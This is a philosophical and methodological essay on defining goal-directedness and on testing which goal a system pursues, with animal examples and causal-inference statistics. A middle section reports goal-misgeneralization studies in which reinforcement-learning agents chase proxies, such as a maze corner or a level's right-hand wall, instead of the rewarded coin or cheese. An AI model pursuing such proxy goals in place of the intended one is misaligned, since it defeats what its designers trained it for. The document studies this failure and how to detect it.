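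A pendulum that is still swinging is a harder case for the definition. Suppose the focal condition is that the bob is at its lowest point half a second after its release. On a one-metre string, a bob released from any small angle will very nearly meet this condition. Released at 4°, the bob is 2.8° from its lowest point after a quarter of a second and moving at 8.9° per second. Released at 2°, it is half as far away and moving half as fast. Each speed suits its distance, and a bob that was 2.8° away but moving at only 4.4° per second would arrive late. Distance and speed can also vary independently, since someone could push the bob. A defender of Sommerhoff can reply that both variables belong to the bob, whereas he required one from the action and one from the environment. The reply is fair, but it depends on already knowing what is acting and what is the environment, which is less obvious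 with kidneys and blood than with a chick and a grain. Philosophers have since devised other cases that the orthogonality condition does not exclude.

One response is to stop trying to exclude such systems. Tugby wonders why we should not say that the ball in the bowl is goal-directed to a lower degree than a homing missile, and notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have been willing to count a magnetic compass as goal-directed. But if the degree depends on the range of variation, the ball's may not be low, since a ball in a bowl a metre across returns to the bottom from anywhere inside. Bedau adds that almost every process that settles into an equilibrium would then have a goal, and that a broken thermostat that held a room at 35 °C would have 35 °C as its goal.

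Bedau concludes that no condition on a system's workings will solve the problem, and that the marble lacks value because nothing benefits from its return to the bottom. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance using an organ that contains a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. The object would move exactly as a marble does in a kitchen bowl, but its movement would contribute to a goal. If he is right, an experimenter could never tell the two apart by pushing them. A modal theorist could answer that the goal belongs to the creature, which shifts its weight when the marble rolls, and that an experimenter could discover this by tilting the ground under its feet.

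## Boorse's definition, and how the three compare

In *Wright on functions*, Boorse (1976) reduced Sommerhoff's account to two conditions, dropping the coenetic variable and the sequence of three moments. An action *A* is directed to a goal *G* if *A* is what *G* requires and if, over some range of changes in the environment, *A* "would have been modified in whatever way was required for G". Bourgeois (2014), in *Purpose and Design in Organisms and Artifacts*, repeats Boorse's example of a cat hunting a bird. The cat's behavior is suited to catching the bird, and if the bird had behaved differently, the cat would have adjusted its behavior to match.

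Christopher Boorse, a philosopher at the University of Delaware, was mainly interested in functions. He held that a part's function is its contribution to some goal of the system it belongs to, so he needed an account of goals that did not rely on functions.

### The two clauses

The first clause concerns what actually happened. It excludes movements unrelated to the goal, such as a chick scratching its ear while a grain lies in front of it. It also excludes bungled attempts. If a chick with a stiff neck turns its head only 10° towards a grain at 20°, it misses. Its peck was not what eating the grain required, though most people would still say it was pecking at the grain. The machine that swung wider and wider around a moving light fails the clause for the same reason.

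The second clause excludes both the dummy and the real chick whose head jerks in a spasm and happens to hit the grain. Each did what the goal required, but neither would have done anything different if the grain had been elsewhere.

The clauses can be written with Braithwaite's *f* for the circumstances. Let $f_0$ be the actual circumstances, $a(f)$ what the system would do in circumstances *f*, $R(f)$ the set of actions that meet the goal's requirements there, and *K* the range of variation. Then

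$$a(f_0) \in R(f_0), \quad\text{and}\quad a(f) \in R(f) \text{ for every } f \text{ in } K$$

As it stands, this formula counts the boulder that falls onto a ledge as goal-directed, since in almost any wind the boulder need only fall as before to hit the ledge. To exclude it, *K* must contain at least one case in which the actual behaviour would not have been enough to achieve the goal. Boorse's word "modified" suggests he had such cases in mind, and Sommerhoff had explicitly required them in 1950.

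The marble in the bowl is harder to exclude, because it changes direction in the way needed to return to the bottom. Boorse's definition contains nothing like Sommerhoff's orthogonality condition, so anyone who wants to exclude the marble has to add that condition.

Bourgeois also recounts an objection by the philosopher Melander that resembles the one about the broken thermostat. If an animal's kidneys began to keep the water in its blood at a lethal level, that level would be their goal under the definition. Boorse replied by appealing to the animal's higher-level goals of survival and reproduction, which such kidneys do not serve. That explains what is wrong with the kidneys (Boorse defined normal function by what is statistically typical of a species), but the lethal level still meets the definition of their goal. Treating it as their goal is correct for someone who wants to predict what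 the kidneys will do after the animal drinks.

### Wright's alternative

Larry Wright thought that behaviour is goal-directed because of the reason it occurs. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, credits this view jointly to Wright and Charles Taylor and states it as two conditions. Behaviour *B* occurs for the sake of *G* if *B* tends to bring *G* about and *B* occurs because it tends to bring *G* about. Since *B* only has to tend to bring *G* about, behaviour can fail and still be goal-directed. A cat that slips on wet leaves as it pounces was still trying to catch the bird, because pouncing tends to catch birds.

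Wright treated functions in a similar way, as effects that explain why a thing is there, and Boorse attacked this theory. In one of Wright's examples, an earthquake leaves a ripple in a factory's conveyor belt, and from then on the belt happens to let only good transistors through. Wright denied that sorting transistors was a function of the belt, since nobody had put the belt there to sort anything. For Boorse, the belt does perform that function, because sorting contributes to the goal of the production line, even though an earthquake caused the ripple.

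The same disagreement arises over goals. Suppose a storm happens to blow scrap metal together into a working torpedo, which turns towards the nearest ship. On Boorse's definition, its first turn is already directed at the ship, provided the torpedo would have turned the other way had the ship been on the other side. Tugby notes that theorists in the tradition of Braithwaite and Nagel can accept this too, because they think having a goal depends on how a system is organised now.

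Whether the torpedo meets Wright's conditions depends on how "because" is read. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that the second condition makes sense only if it refers to the past, so that *B* occurs now because earlier instances of *B* tended to bring *G* about. With that amendment the torpedo has no goal, because it has never turned before. Wright rejected the amendment, and Millikan complained that he had not explained how a truth about the present case could cause something in the present. Koons replies that a tendency is a standing fact about how the world works, and that such facts can help to explain what happens now. On Wright's wording, then, one could argue that the torpedo turns because turning that way tends to close the gap. But this tendency does not explain why the torpedo's parts came to be connected as they are, which was a coincidence.

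Boorse's definition can also exclude cases that Wright's includes. Ice in a rock crevice keeps the crevice open, and the ice is there because the crevice stays open. Koons points out that this meets both of Wright's conditions, though few people would say that the ice is there for the sake of the crevice. Boorse's definition excludes the ice if the range includes warm days, because the ice would then melt and no longer hold the rock apart.

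Trained animals are a less artificial case. Ringen argues in *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* that some behaviour animals learn through reward counts as goal-directed on Wright's analysis. A rat that presses a lever because pressing brings food is a natural example. Whether the press passes Boorse's test depends on what the rat would have done if the food had come from pulling a chain instead. If the experimenter had made the change a minute before the press, the rat would probably have gone on pressing the lever. If the chain had delivered the food throughout training, the rat would have pulled the chain.

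In *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, Nissen (1983) made four objections to Wright. Wright thought that we explain deliberate human action by its consequences, and that we extend this way of talking to animals and machines by metaphor. Nissen denied that human action has this kind of explanation. For example, a person may carry a charm against illness. The charm does not tend to prevent illness, so no such tendency can explain why the person carries it, but a belief in the charm can. If human action isn't explained by its consequences, there is no such explanation to extend to animals and machines.

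Nissen also argued that Wright had not removed the threat of backward causation from descriptions of nonhuman behaviour, and had wrongly assumed that the reference to purpose disappears when we extend the metaphor. These three objections do not affect Boorse's definition, which makes no claim about why the behaviour occurs.

The remaining objection also applies to Boorse's definition. Nissen held that Wright could not account for behaviour directed at impossible goals. Someone who spends years building a perpetual motion machine has a goal, but no step in the work tends to produce such a machine. No step is required for the goal in Boorse's sense either, because nothing would achieve it. $R(f_0)$ is therefore empty, and the first clause fails whatever the inventor does.

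### How wide a range, and what counts as "required"

Boorse asked only that the behaviour adjust over "some range", which is very easy to satisfy if taken literally. A broken toy might swing its head to an unrelated angle for each position of the grain. At the chance rate of one hit in fifteen worked out for the chick, it would hit about four grains out of sixty, and a range made up of just those four positions would satisfy the second clause. To prevent this, one has to choose the range without looking at where the system succeeds, for instance by taking every position between two limits.

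The limits can still be narrow. A chick that follows the grain over 5° meets the definition as fully as one that follows it over 60°. Tugby remarks that any specific minimum would seem somewhat arbitrary. Boorse's definition gives a yes-or-no verdict, which is more informative if the speaker also states the range.

Boorse did not say who should choose the range. But Bourgeois quotes his view that it makes no sense to ask which goal an animal's behaviour aims at, except in so far as the conversation makes this clear. Context could settle the range in the same way. People who say that a chick is pecking at a grain usually have in mind grains within its reach, on an ordinary floor, in daylight, and do not mean that it would have found the grain in the dark.

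Choosing a range fixes which claim the speaker is making, but whether the chick would have followed the grain over 60° does not depend on anyone's interest in it. This is weaker than the view, which Bedau rejects, that human interest decides which systems have goals. He argues that on that view there would have been no goal-directed systems without humans, and forms of life that nobody ever discovers would have no goals. Being interested in a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl would not give the marble a goal either. Under Boorse's definition, though, there is no fact about whether the chick is pecking at the grain unless a range is specified.

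The word "required" causes a different problem. When all three passages in the maze are open, a hungry rat runs through A to reach the food, although B or C would also have led there. If "required" means "necessary", running through A was not required, and the rat fails the first clause. It would pass only if A and B were shut and it took C.

Boorse's discussion of the cat suggests a weaker reading, since there he wrote of behaviour "appropriate for capturing a bird". Bennett, drawing on Taylor, gives a more exact formulation in *Cognitive ethology*. He says an animal has an instrumental property if it is so placed and built that doing *A* soon would bring it to *G* shortly afterwards. The goal *G* can explain the animal's behaviour if, whenever the animal has such a property for some action, it performs that action, provided it is physically able to. This replaces necessary actions with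 sufficient ones. Taken literally, the condition is also too strong, because the rat would have to run through all three passages at once. The obvious fix is to require the rat to perform at least one of the actions that would work, which is how the formula above treats $R(f)$ if that set contains every sufficient action.

With this repair, the first clause no longer allows any failure, because performing an action that is sufficient for the goal in the circumstances brings the goal about. Suppose a chick pecks accurately at a grain glued to the floor. The peck is necessary for eating the grain but not sufficient, so it can be directed at eating on the strict reading of "required" but not on the sufficient reading. A compromise is to count an action as required if it is one of those that would normally achieve the goal, where "normally" sets aside such things as glue. The tester then has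 to specify which things to set aside.

### The definitions side by side

The table takes Braithwaite's definition in its modal reading.

| | Braithwaite | Sommerhoff | Boorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is varied | Everything outside the system that affects the behaviour | The earlier factor on which both response and circumstances depend | The environment, within "some range" |
| What must stay fixed | The system, its initial state and the type of event that counts as the goal | The outcome, and the mechanism that produces the response | The goal, and by implication the system |
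| Is success needed in the actual case? | No, as long as the system would succeed in other conditions | Yes in 1950; in 1969 the response need only match the circumstances | The action must suit the goal; whether it must succeed depends on the meaning of "required" |
| Are degrees allowed? | Yes, by the size of the variancy | Yes, by the range of variation | Not in the definition itself, but a speaker can add them by stating the range |
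| What an observer would have to see | The goal reached in more than one set of conditions | Responses that change in step with the circumstances, where a mismatch would fail | Suitable behaviour in the actual case, and different behaviour wherever the goal called for it |

Braithwaite's definition is the easiest to check and counts the most systems as goal-directed, because it depends only on whether a system reaches the goal. Sommerhoff's gives the observer more guidance than Boorse's about what has to match. Boorse's is easier to apply to a cat hunting a bird in a garden, where nobody could list the variables, but the observer has to judge case by case what catching the bird required.

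### One peck and no more

Suppose a chick sees a grain at +10°, turns its head to +10° and hits it. The experimenter then takes the chick away, and nobody ever sees it peck again.

On Braithwaite's definition, the observer has found one member of the variancy and needs a second. On Sommerhoff's, the observer has seen one row of a table whose other rows are blank. On Boorse's definition, the peck settles whether the first clause is met but gives no evidence about the second.

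The peck is just as directed at the grain if the chick is then taken away. If the chick would have hit a grain at −20° at that moment, that remains true whatever happens to the chick later. Removal matters only on Nissen's reading of Braithwaite, which is based on counting actual successes, because the chick then has only one.

Suppose the peck was a spasm, and the chick's head would have gone to +10° wherever the grain lay. Like the dummy's peck, it is slightly plastic in Braithwaite's sense but fails Sommerhoff's definition. It fails Boorse's if the range extends past +12°, the furthest position at which the beak would still hit the grain. Wright would also reject it, but because the tendency of such jerks to hit grains does not explain why the head jerked. An observer might learn this from the chick's medical history without knowing how the chick would have responded to a grain at −20°.

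## Choosing the rival goals and the conditions that tell them apart

Israel Scheffler argued against Braithwaite using the case of a cat crouching at a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. The cat has caught nothing, so we cannot infer its goal from its successes. As Tugby notes, its crouch fits waiting for a bird as well as waiting for a mouse. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals.

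A modal theorist can answer that the cat is after a mouse because it would have chased one if one had appeared. But it would also have gone for a bowl of cream if someone had put one down. If one such counterfactual were enough, the crouching would be directed at cream too, and at everything else the cat likes. Okasha concludes that a process's actual behaviour heavily underdetermines its goal. He allows that hypothetical behaviour may help, but thinks it is better to look inside the system.

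Hypothetical behaviour does help if the tester asks about the right changes. Adding cream to the room shows only that the cat likes cream. To learn what the crouching is for, one has to ask what would have made the cat crouch somewhere else, or not at all. Suppose someone had plugged the hole while the cat watched. A cat waiting for a mouse would have left, but a cat waiting for cream would have had no reason to. If the owner had always put the cream down in another room, the cat waiting for cream would have been in that room. (A cat that abandons the hole when cream arrives may still have been waiting for a mouse, since one goal can interfere with another.)

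The claim that the cat is after a mouse is hard to test by itself, because most of what the cat does will fit some other goal equally well. The tester has to name the rival goals and find out whether the mouse or one of the rivals best predicts the cat's behaviour.

### Conditions that separate two goals

The most important rival goals are outcomes that have so far occurred together, because past behaviour cannot show which of them the system is pursuing. The tester lists these outcomes, then looks for conditions in which the system would behave differently depending on which one is its goal.

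Suppose a mouse has run the same maze a hundred times and has always ended at the cheese, which was always in the top right corner. For simplicity, the maze is an open five-by-five grid of squares. The mouse starts in the centre, can see the whole grid, and takes a shortest route, moving one square at a time up, down, left or right.

| Where the cheese lies | "Reach cheese" predicts | "Reach corner" predicts | Do the predictions differ? |
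|---|---|---|---|
| Top right corner | Two steps up and two right, in any order | The same | No |
| One square up and one right of the centre | The mouse stops after two steps | The mouse goes on to the corner, crossing the cheese on four of the six shortest routes | Sometimes only in where the mouse stops |
| Top left corner | Two up and two left | Two up and two right | By the third step at the latest |
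| Bottom left corner | Two down and two left | Two up and two right | From the first step |
| Nowhere | Nothing definite | Two up and two right | Not clearly |

With the cheese one square up and one right, a mouse that cares only about reaching the corner and picks at random among the shortest routes will still run over the cheese two times in three. An experimenter who ends each run when the mouse touches the cheese would often mistake this mouse for one that seeks cheese. Putting the cheese in the bottom left corner avoids this mistake.

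The row without cheese is based on an example from Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025). If there is no cheese, every route is equally good for getting it, so random wandering fits "reach cheese" as well as any other behavior. Even a run to the corner would be ambiguous, because the mouse might be looking for cheese where it has always found it. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it moves. The mouse's behavior then couldn't show whether it was trying to reach the black hole.

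Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a formal definition of conditions that do not separate two goals. Let $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ measure how well a way of behaving, $\pi$, serves the goal $R$ in condition $\theta$. Let $\tilde R$ be the rival goal. The condition is non-distinguishing if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

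In words, every best way of pursuing the rival goal is also a best way of pursuing $R$. In any other condition, at least one best way of pursuing the rival goal serves $R$ less well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call these other conditions only "possibly" distinguishing, because the system may still choose a route that serves both goals, as the mouse does when it crosses the cheese on its way to the corner.

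Their definition is one-sided because they wanted to know when training would discourage a program from pursuing the rival goal. A tester can also learn from some conditions that the definition counts as non-distinguishing. Suppose there is cheese in both the top right and bottom left corners. Every shortest route to the top right corner is also a shortest route to cheese, so the condition is non-distinguishing. But if the mouse runs to the bottom left, the tester learns that it was not heading for the top right corner.

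### The cheese, the coin and the right-hand wall

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the cheese experiment on a computer program. They trained it to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes with the cheese always in the top right corner. They used reinforcement learning, in which training makes actions that lead to reward more likely. When they moved the cheese, the program still steered the mouse to the top right corner.

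Langosco and colleagues also ran a better-known experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The character starts at the far left of a level, with obstacles between it and a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. A program trained on such levels has always found the coin at the end of the level. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the program generally ignored it and ran to the end.

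How often a program gets the coin in *CoinRun* is a poor guide to whether it is after the coin, because the coin often lies in its path anyway. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a program trained in the original way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. A program that alternated at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50 per cent. They thought the trained program's small advantage plausibly came from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. They then looked at individual levels, and in one the trained program had run past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, although the coin was still in view and a program that was after it would have turned back.

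The goal "reach the end of the level" also had to be split in two, because levels end at a wall and the program might have been heading for the wall or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the program ran through it all 114 times it got there. This supports "move right". However, another part of the program, which estimates how much reward is coming, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, which supports "reach the wall".

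Later researchers asked how much variety in training it takes to change the result. Langosco and colleagues had found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the program go for coins anywhere. In the cheese maze, however, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training kept producing programs that sought the corner until about 10 per cent of the training levels separated the cheese from the corner. In a similar maze where the rival goal was a dish that usually lay with the cheese, separating the two in about 1 per cent of levels was enough.

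They also explain why a few separating levels may not be enough. Suppose a program can earn at most 1 point per level, and a share *α* of the training levels separate the two goals. A program that pursues the corner perfectly loses at most *α* points per level on average. If *α* is no larger than *ε*, and training stops once a program is within *ε* of the best possible average, the result can be a corner-seeker. Ordinary training can therefore leave a program with the wrong goal even when the reward is correct and some levels separate the two goals.

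In one set of tests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. They coloured each square of a map by how well the program did when the cheese lay there. The map comes close to showing the range of variation. The area of success grew as the researchers included more separating levels in training or used better training methods. A program can reach the cheese in part of the maze and miss it elsewhere, which a test with only one new cheese position would not reveal.

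### Finding the rivals

A tester can overlook a rival goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training methods that do not require anyone to identify the rival goal. These methods favour levels on which the program gets much less reward than it could have. If the program is heading for the corner, these tend to be levels with the cheese somewhere else. In the cheese-and-corner maze, all of these methods produced cheese-seekers when only 1 per cent of the original levels separated the goals. A tester could adapt the idea by searching for conditions in which a system falls furthest short of its supposed goal, and then asking what it was doing instead. But the search needs a good estimate of what the system could have achieved. In a harder task with keys and chests, poor estimates made one of these methods do worse than ordinary training.

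Armstrong and colleagues generated the rival goals with an algorithm that compared images from 50 levels with randomly placed coins to the images that had come with reward in training. It produced two candidates, one corresponding to the coin and the other to the right-hand end of the level. A person could choose between them by looking at one typical image of each. After further training on the coin goal, the game-playing program got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels.

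Other rival goals are easier to foresee. For example, a means that has always been useful can look like an end. In the original keys-and-chests experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded a program only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. They then reversed the proportions, so that a program pursuing keys would behave differently from one pursuing only chests. The program went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

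With animals, an experimenter can instead make the goal unattractive. Okasha describes a test by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. A rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then conditions the rat to dislike that reward. If the rat was pressing to get the reward, it should stop. If it continues, Dickinson counts the pressing as a habit.

Rival goals can also be based on different features of the same object, such as its colour and its shape. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to pass through the line to get there. In that comparison, colour affected the program's choice more than shape did.

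Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, made such comparisons on a much larger scale and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They tested programs on 24 objects, which make 276 pairs, and gave each program 100 runs with each pair. Crosses had the strongest influence on what the programs went for in new mazes, and black had the weakest. The result from a single pair of objects is therefore weak evidence about colour and shape in general. Brown and Young's result may not generalise far either, since they used one type of neural network and one training algorithm, and trained each program only once.

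They also trained 96 programs on one object and then on another. The programs tended to favour features of the earlier object, even when the later training did not reward those features. A list of rivals should therefore include goals the system had in the past. "The goal is the red cross" may also be too simple a description of such a program, because the programs had something closer to a ranking of objects than to a single goal. Brown and Young gave each object a score, and the scores correctly predicted, for about 90 per cent of the pairs not used to set them, which object a program would reach more often.

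### When a system follows a sign of its goal

An experimenter can use a lamp to change the light around Wright's plankton without changing the oxygen, and so find out which of the two they respond to. But this does not show whether their goal is steady light, as Wright thought, or safety from predators, which is the likelier benefit according to Okasha. If the goal is safety, light serves as a sign of danger, so the plankton would move in either case. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, argue that living things generally work in this way. In their view, a marker starts and stops goal-directed behaviour, rather than the goal itself or the object that the behaviour concerns. A marker is a feature of that object, or something systematically associated with it, that the organism could use to achieve its goal.

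Blood clotting is one of their main examples. Its goal is to prevent dangerous blood loss, but platelets cannot detect an injury as such. They respond to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that injuries expose. If a fatty deposit in an artery presents the same sequence, the blood can clot without an injury and block the artery. Markers also stop behaviour. Food takes hours to nourish the tissues, so an animal that ate until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. Stomach stretching is one of the signals that end the meal much sooner.

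Markers complicate the choice of conditions. In experiments that Hill and colleagues cite, toads approached rectangular dummies that moved in the direction of their longer side, as a worm does, although no food was present. Separating the marker from the food showed that the toads followed the marker. If this meant that the marker was their goal, it would be wrong to say that toads hunt worms, and most other animals would be pursuing shapes and smells.

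Hill and colleagues would say that the toad's goal is still food and that approaching a dummy is a mistake. They judge this by a standard of correctness tied to survival, which none of the three modal definitions contains. A modal theorist could instead say that the answer depends on the range of variation. Both hypotheses hold in a garden where everything that moves like a worm is a worm, but only the hypothesis about moving shapes holds if the range includes dummies.

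Longer experiments can sometimes tell two rival goals apart. The roundworm *C. elegans* feeds on bacteria, and some harmful bacteria smell like its food. Worms approach the smell at first, but Hill and colleagues report that some learn from experience to avoid it. A goal of finding food or avoiding harm predicts this change, but a goal of just reaching the smell does not. A failure to learn would have been less informative, because evolution might have matched the smell to food without giving individual worms any way to revise the match.

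### How finely to state a goal

If the mouse follows the cheese wherever the experimenter puts it, "reach cheese" explains its behaviour better than "reach corner", but "reach cheese" still covers many goals. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse is after this piece or any piece, whether it would still go if it could eat the cheese only later, and which part it would choose if someone separated the cheese from its proteins. More generally, they ask how to distinguish a goal described by *n* propositions from one described by the same propositions and one more. They argue that this is very hard without precise definitions of the goals, and that such definitions are impractical outside toy examples. In their view, no behavioural test can distinguish such goals in general.

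A short list of precisely stated goals is easier to deal with. For example, there might be three hypotheses about the goal of a mouse running towards a piece of cheese. In the second condition, the box is transparent and the mouse has learned how it works.

| Condition | "This piece" predicts | "Any cheese" predicts | "Any cheese, within a minute" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second piece lies nearer | Runs past it to the original piece | Takes the nearer piece | Takes the nearer piece |
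| The original piece, now the only one, is in a box that opens in an hour | Waits at the box | Waits at the box | Does not wait |

Each hypothesis predicts a different pair of results, so these two conditions are enough to separate all three.

The same method works for longer lists. To find out whether a qualification such as "fresh" is part of the goal, the tester offers stale cheese that meets every other qualification. If the mouse goes for it, freshness is not required. Ten qualifications allow 1,024 goals, since each may or may not be required, but ten such offers are enough to identify the right one. This assumes that each qualification is either required or irrelevant, whatever the others are. If the mouse accepts stale cheese only when it is close by, the assumption fails, and the tester may have to try all 1,024 combinations.

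No list of rival goals is complete, because someone can always add another qualification. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that trials cannot specify a goal in every detail. But this argument alone does not support their further conclusion that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. The tester's interests determine which goals are listed, just as they determine the choice of range, but they do not determine whether the mouse runs past the nearer piece.

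Some qualifications could never affect what the mouse does. "Reach cheese" and "reach cheese that has mass" predict the same behaviour in every possible condition, since all cheese has mass. On a modal account, these are two descriptions of one goal.

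## Using repeated trials in place of what one system would have done

A mouse's run through a maze on Tuesday happens only once, so anyone asking where the mouse would have gone if the cheese had been elsewhere has to look at another run, as Scheffler noted of Braithwaite's theory. This could be the same mouse's run on Wednesday or a different mouse's run. Whether it is good evidence about Tuesday's run depends on several assumptions, which statisticians have worked out in detail because they face the same problem when they ask whether a treatment worked.

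Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named it the fundamental problem of causal inference. He used a framework that he credited to the statistician Donald Rubin. Let *u* be a unit, *t* a treatment and *c* an alternative to it. $Y_t(u)$ is the response that the unit would give under *t*, and $Y_c(u)$ the response that it would give under *c*. The effect of *t* on *u*, relative to *c*, is

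$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

Each unit gets either *t* or *c*, so nobody observes both terms. In one of Holland's examples, a child spends a year on a new arithmetic course. The test at the end gives one term, but the score the same child would have had after a year of the standard course can never be observed.

In *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences*, Imbens and Rubin define a unit as whatever the action applies to, such as a physical object, a firm or a person. For a goal hypothesis about one peck, the unit is the chick at that moment and the "treatment" is the position of the grain. If the hypothesis is true, moving the grain from 0° to 20° should change the angle of the chick's head by about 20° without changing its success. For the dummy, the same move should change its success but not the angle of its head.

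Holland describes two ways of dealing with responses that nobody can observe. In what he calls the scientific solution, the researcher assumes that the missing trial would have produced the same response as some other trial. In the statistical solution, the researcher estimates an average over many units instead of a result for a single one.

### What the substitute trials must have in common

If the tester uses different chicks, the simplest assumption is that they are alike in the respects that matter. Holland calls this unit homogeneity, meaning that two units would respond identically to *t* and identically to *c*. One chick's peck at a grain on the left and another's at a grain on the right then count as two rows of the same table. Experimenters make the assumption plausible by preparing the animals carefully, for example taking chicks from one hatch and feeding them at the same hour.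 But animals that look identical may still differ, for example if one chick sees poorly with its right eye.

Using the same chick throughout avoids that difficulty but requires two other assumptions. The chick's response to a given position must not depend on when the trial takes place, and earlier trials must not affect later ones. Holland's example is a light switch. People think they know what the light would do with the switch on or off because they can flick the switch back and forth. They would lose this confidence if the light had been flickering all evening for no apparent reason.

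Repeated trials change an animal more than they change a light switch. A chick that pecks at twenty grains also eats them, so by the fifteenth it may be too full to care where the grain is. A rat gets tired, and after finding food on the left three times, it may go left the fourth time out of habit.

A crossover design, in which half the animals meet the conditions in one order and half in the other, partly addresses this. Suppose tiredness cuts the rats' success from 90 per cent on their first run to 80 per cent on their second, wherever the food is. If every rat starts with the food on the left, success will appear to be 10 points lower when the food is on the right. If half of them start with the food on the right, success averages 85 per cent for both sides.

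The design fails when one condition affects the next run more than the other does. Suppose the dish on the left holds a full meal and the dish on the right a crumb. Rats that start on the left are full by their second run, and only 40 per cent of them reach the food, while rats that start on the right still succeed 90 per cent of the time on theirs. The averages become 90 per cent for the left and 65 per cent for the right. Comparing only the first runs gives the correct answer, 90 per cent for each, but discards half the data. It is also equivalent to using a fresh animal for every trial, which again requires assuming that different animals are alike.

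The goal also has to stay the same across trials. A full rat stops looking for food, even though it is no worse at finding it. Sometimes the new condition itself removes the goal. Tugby recounts Nissen's example of a person who wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. If a tester fitted an intimidating lock and the person gave up, this would not show that the person had never wanted to open the door. More trials would not help, because the goal would disappear in every one. The tester can check for this by restoring the original condition straight afterwards. If the person then tries the key in the old lock, the goal was probably only suspended.

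Finally, the condition an animal is tested in must not depend on the state it is in. Suppose a keeper has twenty chicks, ten hungry and ten full. The hungry ones hit a grain on either side, and the full ones ignore it on either side. The keeper puts the grain on the left for the first ten chicks to come forward, which are the hungry ones, and on the right for the rest. All ten chicks tested on the left hit the grain, and none of those tested on the right do. Moving the grain would not have changed whether any chick hit it, but the results make it look as if chicks can peck only to the left.

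Assigning the chicks at random would put about five hungry ones in each group, and both groups would hit the grain about half the time. Random assignment also tends to balance differences that nobody has thought of. But it only lets the tester estimate an average over the group, which may not be true of any individual chick.

### When the totals hide two kinds of animal

Suppose 32 rats run a maze with food on either the left or the right. Sixteen of them go wherever the food is, and the other sixteen always turn left. The success rate is 100 per cent when the food is on the left and 50 per cent when it is on the right.

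Now suppose that 32 other rats are all alike. Each always succeeds when the food is on the left and has an even chance of succeeding when it is on the right. The expected success rates are the same as in the earlier, mixed group. But "this rat's turn was directed at the food" is true of half the rats in the mixed group and false of the others, whereas the rats in the uniform group do not differ from one another.

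Telling the groups apart requires testing each rat several times with the food on the right. One run on each side is not enough, because in both groups about 16 rats would succeed on both sides and about 16 would succeed only on the left. Extra runs with the food on the left would not help, since every rat succeeds there. The table shows the expected results if each rat has five runs with the food on the right.

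| Successes in five runs with food on the right | Rats in the mixed group | Rats in the uniform group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 16 | 1 |

Each group has 80 successes in 160 runs, so a report that gave only the total would lose the difference.

This test depends on earlier runs not affecting later ones. If every rat in a third group chose a turn at random the first time the food was on the right, then repeated that turn in every run, half would succeed five times and half never, as in the mixed group. Mixing in some runs with the food on the left would reveal this repetition, because the rats that had settled on turning right would miss the food.

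As another check, Holland suggests dividing the population into subgroups and estimating the effect in each. If the estimates differ, the treatment cannot have the same effect on every unit. In the mixed group, this works only if the tester divides the rats by something connected with the difference between them. Comparing breeding colonies will reveal the difference if the rats that follow the food come mostly from one colony, but comparing males with females will not if both sexes contain the same share of each kind. Similar results across subgroups are therefore weak evidence that the animals are all alike.

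Totals do put limits on what individual runs would have done. Let $p_L$ and $p_R$ be the success rates with food on the left and on the right, in a large experiment with random assignment. Assume also that there is a fact about how each run would have gone with the food on either side. The share of runs that would have succeeded on both sides is then at least $p_L + p_R - 1$ and at most the smaller of the two rates. With rates of 100 and 50 per cent, both limits are 50 per cent, so half of all runs in each group would have reached the food wherever it was. The totals don't show whether those runs all belong to the same sixteen rats.

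The limits become looser as the number of conditions grows. If chicks hit the grain 95 per cent of the time at each of seven positions, the misses at different positions might all come from different pecks. Seven times 5 per cent is 35 per cent, so the results guarantee only that at least 65 per cent of pecks would have hit the grain at every position. The modal definitions require success across the whole range, and a high rate in each condition separately is weaker evidence of that than it looks.

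The uniform group raises a further problem. Its rats are not guessing, because a rat that guessed would also fail half the time with food on the left. Each rat may instead notice the food on half its runs and turn left whenever it does not. The group then contains two kinds of run rather than two kinds of rat, so running the same rat again cannot show which kind an earlier run was. The tester needs some sign that appears during the run. Suppose that, when the food is on the right, rats that look both ways before turning always find it and rats that do not look always miss it. If a rat looks both ways and then turns left, that is evidence that it would have turned right if the food had been there.

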